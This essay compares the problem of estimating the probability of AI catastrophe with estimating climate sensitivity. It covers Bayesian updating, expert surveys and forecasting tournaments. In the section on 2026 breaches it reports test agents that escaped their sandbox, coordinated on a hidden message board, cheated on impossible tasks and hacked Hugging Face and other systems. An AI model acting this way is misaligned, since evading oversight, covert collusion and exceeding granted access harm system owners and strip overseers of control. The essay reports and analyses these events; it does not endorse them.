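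His better argument was that decision-makers will inevitably assign probabilities themselves, without the techniques experts have for controlling known biases. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes this view, and also cites people who think the models, their parameters and their interactions are too uncertain or contested for elicited probabilities to represent the uncertainty properly. One of its references is a 2004 paper by Robert Lempert and colleagues. They accept that probability distributions for emissions can help show which uncertainties matter most, but add that decision-makers may have good reason to expect the 21st century to differ in important ways from the 20th.

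The dispute is easier to resolve for a planner than for a forecaster. The IPCC's scenarios assumed no new climate policy, so the planner could use probabilities for them as a baseline and then add the effects of her own policy. A single probability distribution for warming in 2100 that also included future climate policy would have the same defect as a headline probability of AI catastrophe, because both would already include a guess about the policy she is choosing.

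Even the baseline isn't fully separate from policy. Schneider notes that a climate policy can encourage private investment in cleaner technology, which gets cheaper as companies gain experience with it. The policy then changes the carbon and energy terms in Kaya's identity by more than its immediate effect. In 2006, Schneider complained that almost no economic model included this feedback. An AI planner faces a similar problem if a safety rule creates an industry of testers who make later rules cheaper to follow.

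### Tipping points that depend on emissions

Some climate economists have built endogenous risk into their models. *Watch Your Step* (2014), by Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger, adds a tipping point to a model based on DICE. The planner knows that the climate may change abruptly and irreversibly once the temperature passes some threshold, but she doesn't know where the threshold is. Her emissions affect the chance of crossing it. In one version, crossing it raises climate sensitivity, so policy affects a quantity that Millner and colleagues treat as a constant of nature.

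The model still has a fixed prior over where the threshold might be. In an invented example where the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, a policy that lets warming peak at 2°C has a 17% chance of crossing it, and one that lets warming peak at 3°C has a 50% chance. The planner can also learn where the threshold is not, but she has to take part of the risk to do so. If warming reaches 2°C and nothing happens, the threshold must be higher, and the chance of crossing it on the way to 3°C falls to 40%.

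Lemoine and Traeger found that the possibility of tipping lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. Their later paper, *Ambiguous Tipping Points* (2016), added ambiguity aversion, which can affect the optimal policy through both the chance of tipping and the policy's different value before and after tipping. In their simulations, ambiguity aversion raised the optimal carbon tax only slightly. Ambiguity methods can therefore handle probabilities that depend on policy, but including such probabilities doesn't necessarily make the methods more important.

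A planner could try the same construction for AI. The unknown threshold would be the level of capability at which people lose control of AI systems, and each policy would determine how far and how fast developers raised capability. The concerned camp might place the threshold close to today's systems, while the skeptics might place it very far away or doubt that it exists. But safety research could raise the threshold and careless deployment could lower it, so the planner's prior would also have to describe the size of these effects. Both camps would also have to accept a common scale of capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor are unlikely to accept one that runs up to superintelligence.

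## How much evidence can narrow the disagreement

If the two camps can't agree on a scale of capability, the planner might prefer to wait for evidence that brings them closer together. Climate scientists have been collecting evidence about climate sensitivity for more than 40 years, and their experience gives some idea of how long that could take.

### The same range for 34 years

In 1979, the meteorologist Jule Charney and eight colleagues wrote *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* for the US National Academy of Sciences. From a few runs of two groups' models, they estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013, even though scientists by then had 34 more years of temperature records, satellites that measured the heat entering and leaving the atmosphere, ice cores going back 800,000 years, and dozens of models.

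| Assessment | Range for climate sensitivity | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney's committee, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | none |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6 to 3.9°C | 3.1°C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4°C | 3°C |

The 2013 panel even withdrew the best estimate, because different kinds of evidence pointed to different values.

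Charney's committee didn't calculate a probability for its range in 1979, whereas the IPCC gave its 2013 range a probability of at least 66%, so scientists probably had better grounds for the range by then. But an economist who entered either range in DICE would have got much the same spread of results.

### Three kinds of evidence about one number

The estimated range of climate sensitivity narrowed after Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) combined three kinds of evidence in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. All three are evidence about λ, the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming.

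Process studies examine the terms that make up λ, especially clouds. Satellite observations show how low clouds respond to unusually warm sea below them, and simulations with very small grid boxes can represent clouds that a global model has to estimate. Adding up the terms gives a λ of about 1.3, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 3°C.

The warming record constrains λ as a whole. Rearranging the energy balance gives

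λ = (F − N) / T.

The surface has warmed by about 1.1°C (T), and the planet is taking up about 0.8 watts per square metre (N). If human activity has added 2.7 watts (F), λ is 1.7 and the sensitivity is 2.3°C. But F is uncertain, because pollution particles offset some greenhouse warming by reflecting sunlight and nobody knows exactly how much. If F is 2.0, the sensitivity is 3.6°C, and if F is 3.5, it is 1.6°C. Parts of the Pacific and the Southern Ocean have also warmed less than scientists expect them to in the long run, which has probably made λ look larger than it will be later. The warming record is therefore weak evidence against high sensitivities.

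Evidence from past climates is better at ruling those out. At the height of the last ice age, the air held less carbon dioxide and ice sheets reflected more sunlight, which together took away roughly 8 watts per square metre. The planet was about 5 to 7°C colder than before industrialisation. Over thousands of years N is close to zero, so the same equation gives a sensitivity of between 2.4 and 3.4°C. A sensitivity of 6°C would imply about 12°C of cooling, roughly twice what fossils and other traces indicate.

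Sherwood and colleagues turned each kind of evidence into a likelihood, which is how probable the observations would be for each possible value of λ. Where the errors are independent, the likelihoods multiply. In an invented example with independent errors, the evidence from process studies is one-fifth as probable at a sensitivity of 6°C as at 3°C, the warming record is half as probable, and the evidence from past climates is one-tenth as probable. Together, the evidence is one-hundredth as probable at 6°C as at 3°C, although no single kind would be decisive.

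"An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence" gives a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C in its main calculation. Under other assumptions, including a prior that gave more weight to high sensitivities, the range stayed between 2.3 and 4.5°C. The IPCC reached similar figures in 2021 from the same kinds of evidence.

The argument over climate sensitivity continues. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models*, Myhre and colleagues (2025) compared models with the increase in N that satellites have measured since 2001, and found that models with low sensitivities reproduce it poorly. James Hansen and colleagues went further the same year in *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, arguing that pollution had hidden more warming than the IPCC estimates and that the sensitivity is about 4.5°C. Most climate scientists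 would put it lower, but both sides can enter their estimates of F in the same equation.

### Models that ran hot

Some of the climate models in the generation that the IPCC used in 2021 were much more sensitive than earlier models. Mark Zelinka and colleagues found in 2020 that climate sensitivity ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C across 27 models of that generation and exceeded 4.5°C in ten. They attributed the higher values mostly to how the models simulated clouds outside the tropics.

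Several of these hot models also produced more warming over recent decades than thermometers had recorded, and one simulated about twice as much cooling during the last ice age as the evidence suggests. The IPCC had usually treated every model's projection as equally good, but in 2021 it based its temperature projections partly on how well the models matched past warming and partly on its own range for climate sensitivity, so the hot models counted for less. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues complained in *Nature* the following year that many studies of climate impacts were still averaging in the hot models.

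A climate model's errors about past warming help a planner judge its projections because the same λ, or nearly the same, governs past and future warming. To give a camp in the AI debate less weight on similar grounds, the planner would need a past result that depends on whatever determines the risk of catastrophe.

### Updating two camps on the same evidence

With a set of priors, the usual approach is to update each prior separately by Bayes' rule and keep the results as the new set. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For a catastrophe D, new evidence E and camp m,

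odds_m(D after E) = odds_m(D before E) × L_m,

where L_m = P_m(E | D) / P_m(E | not D). L_m is the likelihood ratio, or how many times likelier camp m considers the evidence if a catastrophe is coming than if none is. The planner needs this number from every camp as well as its overall estimate of the risk.

At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the skeptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. If we treat each median as one person's belief, the skeptic's odds are 0.0012 and the concerned person's are 0.25, about 208 times as high. The table shows how their beliefs would change if both accepted the same likelihood ratio.

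| Shared likelihood ratio | Skeptic | Concerned person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71.4% | 70.2 |
| 100 | 10.7% | 96.2% | 85.4 |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | 99.96% | 7.6 |

Both people fully accept very strong evidence, 100 times more likely under catastrophe, yet the gap between their probabilities more than quadruples. The gap would peak at 87 percentage points if the evidence were about 58 times more likely under catastrophe, and would shrink with stronger evidence. The concerned person's odds are 208 times the skeptic's in every row because the evidence multiplies both sets of odds by the same number. Reassuring evidence closes the gap in percentage points much sooner because the concerned person's probability has further to fall.

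The planner could still learn a great deal from evidence that leaves the camps far apart. Suppose E had a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe was coming and a 0.5% chance otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 100. The concerned person would have given E an overall probability of 10.4%, and the skeptic only 0.56%. If the planner began with equal second-order weights, Bayes' rule would shift them to about 95:5, and her average estimate of the risk would rise from 10% to 92%. A maxmin planner has no such weights. She would keep both priors unless she adopted a rule for discarding those that predict badly. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed one such rule in 1993, which keeps only the priors that gave the evidence the highest probability.

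Evidence usually bears on an intermediate claim rather than directly on catastrophe. Let H be the claim that capable AI systems are hard to control, and suppose the two people hold the following invented views.

| | Skeptic | Concerned person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that H is true | 10% | 60% |
| Risk of catastrophe if H is true | 1% | 32% |
| Risk of catastrophe if H is false | 0.02% | 2% |
| Overall risk | 0.12% | 20% |
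| Overall risk after evidence 100 times likelier under H | 0.92% | 31.8% |

After the evidence, both sides are more than 90% sure of H, the claim that AI would be hard to control. The ratio of their odds on catastrophe falls from about 210 to 50, because the skeptic revises their estimate more than someone who already half expected H to be true. But the gap between their probabilities of catastrophe, in percentage points, is wider than before. No further evidence for H can raise the skeptic's probability of catastrophe above 1%, because the remaining dispute is about what would follow if AI were hard to control.

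People who start with different priors normally converge given enough shared evidence, provided that neither has ruled out what the other believes. Climate scientists benefit from this because each year of measurements gives them more evidence about λ. But a planner assessing AI risk can't collect repeated observations of an event that would prevent any further observation.

### Whether short-run accuracy identifies the better forecasters

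In the AI debate, the counterpart to down-weighting the hot models would be for a planner to give more weight to forecasters whose short-run predictions have come true. Before the first big attempt at this, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that it would be difficult, because feedback on accuracy is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

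The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 preceded the adversarial collaboration. Its 169 participants made their final changes to their forecasts on October 31 that year, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers report how the participants did on the 38 of 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

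Both groups underestimated AI progress. The questions covered three benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) and the year an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
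| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. These results aren't independent, because all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and someone who underestimated it on one question was likely to underestimate it on the others. For a planner, the combined evidence is therefore closer to a single factor of two to four in the experts' favour than to the factor of about 65 obtained by multiplying the four ratios. A factor of 65 would overwhelm most starting weights.

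That lead also disappeared across all 38 questions, which covered topics including bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy, with the Forecasting Research Institute finding no significant difference between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

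Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, or another that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours such rules. The no-change rule would also correctly predict no AI catastrophe every year until one occurred.

The most important result for the planner is that short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and the most accurate quarter of participants didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of the risk by 2100 than the least accurate quarter. The study therefore gives her little reason to shift weight towards either camp. It doesn't show that accuracy and good judgment about catastrophe are unrelated, since 38 questions, many of them about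 other subjects, are a small sample. More questions resolve in 2030, which will allow a test over eight years instead of three.

The participants' failure to persuade each other in four months of discussion would be odd if they were all using Bayes' rule to weigh the same evidence. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that they may have looked for confirming evidence instead, and more so when the result was less likely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried others were. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a person who expects AI to become dangerous only after it passes some threshold would also make ordinary forecasts for the next three years and extreme ones for the next 80.

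### What the newer surveys can and can't show

Surveys of AI risk since 2022 have produced enough results to support almost any trend. Because the surveys differed in their respondents and in the outcomes they covered, a planner who arranged the results by date would mostly be measuring those differences.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the figures from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Earlier sections covered the other two surveys in the table.

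| Survey | What counts as catastrophe | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Extinction, or an extreme and lasting collapse | To 2100 | Medians of 0.12% and 20% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No deadline | Median of 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, among other harms | To 2030 | About 17% for misalignment alone |
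| LEAP experts, May and June 2026 | Death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years | To 2050 | Median of 2% |

The LEAP experts are different people answering a different question, and many of them may never have belonged to either camp. Their 2% is therefore not evidence that the camps are converging, even though it lies between 0.12% and 20%.

The AI Impacts series at least repeats its main question. The median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% a year later, while the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042. But the survey draws a new group of researchers each time, only about 10% of those invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The doubling may also exaggerate the change because, according to Portfolio, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%. If a few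 dozen of the roughly 1,500 people had chosen a smaller number, the median would have been lower. The spread of answers is more informative. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

To tell whether people have changed their minds, the planner needs the same people to answer the same question twice. LEAP did this with a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

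This is convergence within one panel, and it happened in nine months. However, it concerns how much AI will matter, and someone can expect AI to matter as much as electricity without expecting it to kill anyone. The superforecasters in LEAP also weren't selected as skeptics. Of all participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

LEAP asked about catastrophe in its next round, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the medians but no earlier answers from the same people for comparison. The following round was about AI's benefits, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The panel's newest figures on catastrophe therefore predate the most dramatic evidence of the year.

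### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* describes what the research groups METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's records. About 1,200 agents that weren't supposed to communicate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a hidden message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some had been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. In a separate incident, agents attacked OpenAI's own internal networks.

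Similar cases followed at other companies. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems during the year.

How far this incident should move each camp depends on the likelihood ratio that camp assigns to it, and the two camps can defend different ratios. To a concerned observer, the agents got around their controls, cooperated and took resources nobody had offered them, much as the fourth step in Carlsmith's chain describes. A skeptic can point out that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to test hacking ability, that the agents were trying to get a better score, and that ordinary security work would have stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as a normal technology also includes accidents and misalignment, so it didn't rule out such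 an event.

If the concerned person thinks the breaches are three times as likely when a catastrophe is coming, their estimate rises from 20% to about 43%. If the skeptic thinks the breaches are equally likely either way, the skeptic's estimate stays at 0.12%, and the ratio between the two people's odds triples to more than 600. Some Forecasting Research Institute panelists said in their comments for LEAP that they expected early warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A skeptic who shares that view could even lower their estimate after a breach that killed nobody.

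No published survey seems to have asked the same people the same question about catastrophe before and after July, so the only evidence is individual reactions. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, an account of an AI conference that October, Pariser (2026) reports that an unnamed head of an AI lab said the Hugging Face incident had substantially increased his concern about losing control. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) thinks this remark may have drawn attention because it came soon after the hack. Without an earlier estimate from Hubinger for the same question, we can't tell whether his level of concern had changed.

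Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had more reason than most to take the attack seriously, but in November he still called the probability of an existential catastrophe "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). He has an interest in that view because his company's business depends on access to open models, and safety researchers have some interest in the opposite view. Exame also notes that measuring failures like these helps engineers build protections but does not provide a rate for a future catastrophe.

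Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) finds that people who already feared AI have become much more alarmed, and that some more skeptical observers have partly changed their minds. Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research until progress becomes extremely fast, in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. They are prominent members of a small community and read much of the same evidence and each other's work, so a planner shouldn't count their views as separate observations.

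Narayanan and Kapoor have not moved in that direction. In October 2026, AI as Normal Technology republished their 2024 essay against probabilities of AI catastrophe, with a new introduction in which they call current estimates no more rigorous than the old ones. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. They object to these estimates because no validated model or method supports them, and a hack doesn't provide one.

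### Fast data on capabilities

The AI dispute could settle much faster than the climate one, because AI researchers get new results every few weeks, while climate scientists had to wait decades for the planet to warm. This is at least partly right for capabilities. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 94% by September 2026. The median forecast of AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one, which mathematicians have yet to confirm fully.

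Forecasters can learn from misses like these, and disputes about next year's benchmark scores don't last long. Todd had assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might slip back towards the older trend, but dropped that assumption by the end of 2025 and made better forecasts afterwards.

The same 18 months also gave the other side some support. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept all the benchmark results and still expect slow adoption, while the forecast from Kokotajlo's group never required the wider economy to change first. Todd estimates that actual progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

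In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow. If progress is rapid, with AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work, the figure is 10%. Knowing today exactly how fast AI will improve by 2030 could thus change the median estimate about fivefold. That is a large change for one piece of information, but the two camps' odds differ by a factor of 208, and much of that difference would presumably remain even if they agreed about every benchmark.

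Data on harm would be more relevant. Harford suggests that smaller losses of money or life, which people can observe, might tell us something about larger ones. Insurers reason this way about floods. For AI, a planner can use the LEAP experts' forecasts to estimate how much a smaller disaster would change their view of a larger one. The median expert gives a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 2% probability to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by then. Nearly any such catastrophe would also count as the smaller event. If the two medians belonged to one person, the smaller event would raise that person's estimate of the catastrophe only from 2% to about 3.2% (0.02 / 0.62), because they already thought the smaller event was likely.

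The camps also disagree about whether small harms predict large ones. The concerned camp's worst case is a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win, as in *AI 2027*, so several years without incident would reassure its members only a little. Skeptics tend to expect failures to appear in use, while they are still small enough to fix. The two camps would therefore assign different likelihood ratios to ten years without a serious accident, and to ten years with many.

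Even on capabilities, the camps may not see the same data. On November 5, 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks there. METR concluded that development, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, and one skeptic replied that the report was missing too much. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood had only six days with limited records, which did not cover the period of the attack on OpenAI's own networks.

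A scientist who doubts an estimate of climate sensitivity can download the temperature record and repeat the calculation. A skeptic who can't see Anthropic's data must largely rely on a judgment of how far to trust METR, and the two camps are unlikely to trust it equally. Before the next inspection of this kind, the planner could ask both camps to write down how probable each possible result would be if a catastrophe were coming, and how probable if it weren't. This would give her their likelihood ratios before either camp knew which answer would suit it.

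## Simulated distributions and stated opinions as priors

Likelihoods that the camps write down before an inspection would still be opinions, like their estimates of catastrophe. The 20 densities for climate sensitivity also depend partly on scientists' judgement, which can matter more than the data at the upper end of the range. The densities look more solid because each comes from a published study that a critic can check.

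### From model runs to a published curve

One of the 20 curves comes from a study that Chris Forest and colleagues published in *Science* in 2002. They used a simplified climate model that averages conditions around each circle of latitude, so it runs fast enough for many repetitions. In outline, they did the following:

1. They chose three uncertain quantities to vary: climate sensitivity, the rate at which heat mixes into the deep ocean, and the cooling effect of pollution particles.
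2. They simulated the climate of the 20th century with many combinations of the three.
3. They compared each simulation with temperatures measured at the surface, in the upper air and in the deep ocean. A mismatch counted for less if natural fluctuations could have caused it, and they estimated the size of those fluctuations from long runs of other climate models.
4. They worked out how probable the measurements were under each combination, and multiplied the result by a prior.
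5. They added up the results over all values of the other two quantities, which left a curve for climate sensitivity alone.

A flat prior, which treats all climate sensitivities in a range as equally likely, gave a 90% range of 1.4 to 7.7°C. With a prior based on expert judgement, the top of the range was much lower.

Nearly every step involves judgement, but the choice of prior matters most for the upper tail. Millner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that observations constrain the tails poorly and that the tails depend heavily on each scientist's subjective choice of prior. They add that if no single distribution can describe scientists' beliefs before they see the data, none can describe their beliefs afterwards.

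A flat prior isn't neutral, because a prior that is flat in one quantity isn't flat in another. Sensitivity, for example, is about 3.9 divided by λ, the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree of warming. Suppose the data give an estimate for λ of 1.3, with a standard error of 0.4. One scientist starts with a flat prior on sensitivity and another with a flat prior on λ, and both consider only sensitivities between 1 and 10°C.

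| Chance that sensitivity exceeds 6°C | Flat prior on sensitivity | Flat prior on λ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data | 44% | 7% |
| After the data | 18% | 4% |

The two scientists have the same measurements, and either could call their prior uninformative. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves argued in 2011 that a flat prior on climate sensitivity is unreasonable because it treats extreme values as likely from the start. They thought sensible priors put the 95% upper limit close to 4°C.

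With steep damages and strong ambiguity aversion, nearly all the adjusted weight in the climate calculation went to the most pessimistic probability density. A planner's policy could therefore depend on one research group's choice of prior.

The set also contains a curve that is close to pure opinion. In 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper made a distribution for climate sensitivity by treating the Charney committee's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C as a 90% interval and fitting a smooth curve to it. Their curve is still easier to dispute than most opinions, because anyone who thinks the range should be a 66% interval can redraw it.

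### When climate scientists state their opinions

Climate researchers also ask experts for probabilities, which is called expert elicitation. For a study published in 2010, Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face. They gave each scientist the same three paths of extra heat trapped by human activity and asked for a probability distribution of the warming along each. The scientists therefore didn't have to guess what governments would do about emissions, whereas people who state a probability of AI catastrophe usually have to guess what governments will do about AI.

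The climate scientists' answers differed widely. For a moderate path to 2050, their median estimates of further warming ranged from 0.8 to 1.8°C, and some of their 50% probability ranges didn't overlap. Ten of the 14 gave more than a 17% chance to a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C. But all named clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about warming, so they agreed on what to study next. By contrast, the concerned and skeptical camps on AI risk shared only one top crux, which was about their own peers.

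In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 experts how much ice Greenland and Antarctica would lose, because computer models of ice sheets weren't good enough to predict it. They first tested the experts on questions from the field whose answers were already known to the researchers. They gave more weight to experts whose ranges contained the truth about as often as the experts claimed, without being uselessly wide. With 5°C of warming by 2100, the weighted median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm.

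The researchers also asked how the processes were connected, for example whether fast ice loss in one region would make it more likely in another. Allowing for these links raised the estimates by about 15%. In 2021 the IPCC used the study for sea-level projections that it labelled low confidence.

So reliance on stated opinion doesn't separate AI risk from climate risk. The ice specialists, though, had satellite measurements of the ice they were forecasting and agreed on the physics of how it flows. They could also be tested on questions about ice. Weighting AI experts by their accuracy on test questions would require questions about benchmark scores or accidents, and accuracy on those has so far shown little connection with beliefs about catastrophe.

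### Asking for the probability of an AI catastrophe

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe usually start with a single survey question. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the three versions of the survey's question on extinction, of which each respondent saw only one.

| What the question asked about | Median answer |
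|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% |
| The same outcome, caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% |

Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the event in the second version of the question can't be more probable than the event in the first. But the median answer to the second version is twice as high. No respondent contradicted themselves, since nobody answered both versions, but the mention of control may have made people think of a route to disaster that they didn't consider when asked the broader question. The share of respondents who gave more than 10% also varied with the wording, from 41.2% to 51.4%.

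The form of the answer can matter far more. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament asked 912 college graduates for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause, and the median was 5%. In a follow-up, they gave people examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of a percentage. The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Because both changed at once, it isn't clear whether the examples or the odds had more effect. Superforecasters are used to odds and many experts already had settled views, so both groups were probably less susceptible. But the public's 5% estimate reflects the questionnaire as much as people's beliefs about the risk.

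The answer also leaves out most of what Forest's five steps would show. Someone could reach 10% by multiplying a chain of probabilities, by thinking about how humans have treated other species, or by repeating what a respected colleague said. Harford reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Another person might give the same 10% after years of work and refuse to change it. Dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and ignorance, as Lohn does, would record part of this difference, but the usual surveys don't collect that information.

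Listeners then interpret the number differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her estimate was only 15%. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) quotes Neil Thompson of MIT, one of Saeri's co-authors, as saying that nuclear power and aviation would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. He is surely right, but engineers in those industries estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and engines, each of which a regulator can dispute. The comparison shows how alarming the survey answers would be if they were accurate, but it isn't evidence that they are.

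### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and that none of them works for AI catastrophe. The first is to use past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

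The next possibility is theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but even a perfect estimate would not show whether people could control such a system.

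That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. The participants' written explanations rarely relied on a quantitative model, and Narayanan and Kapoor found the reasoning much like anyone else's speculation about superintelligence. They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting.

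The argument is more convincing as an objection to treating a survey median as a measurement than as a claim that the numbers contain no information. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of past cases is a matter of degree, and the ice specialists had no example of a modern ice sheet collapsing either.

Part of their case also rests on a calculation that overstates how hard it is to detect exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million questions to be 95% sure of telling which is better with a logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, and conclude that nobody can detect such exaggeration. But they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so the difference in their scores is mostly luck. If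 both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. By the same reasoning, about 110,000 questions would then be enough, and only about 1,100 of those would concern such rare events, which is feasible for a forecasting tournament. For a forecaster who never goes below 1 in 10,000, however, researchers would need about 110,000 rare events, so the objection still holds for very small risks.

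Narayanan and Kapoor make a further point about error, which is that no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had already suggested what to do about this. Write A for the claim that the argument behind an estimate is sound. Then

P(D) = P(D | A) P(A) + P(D | not A) P(not A).

The chance that an argument is flawed can be estimated from evidence outside it, for instance from how often similar scientific papers turn out to be wrong. Ord and colleagues applied this to safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, which gave risks so small that the chance of a mistake in the calculations mattered more than the result.

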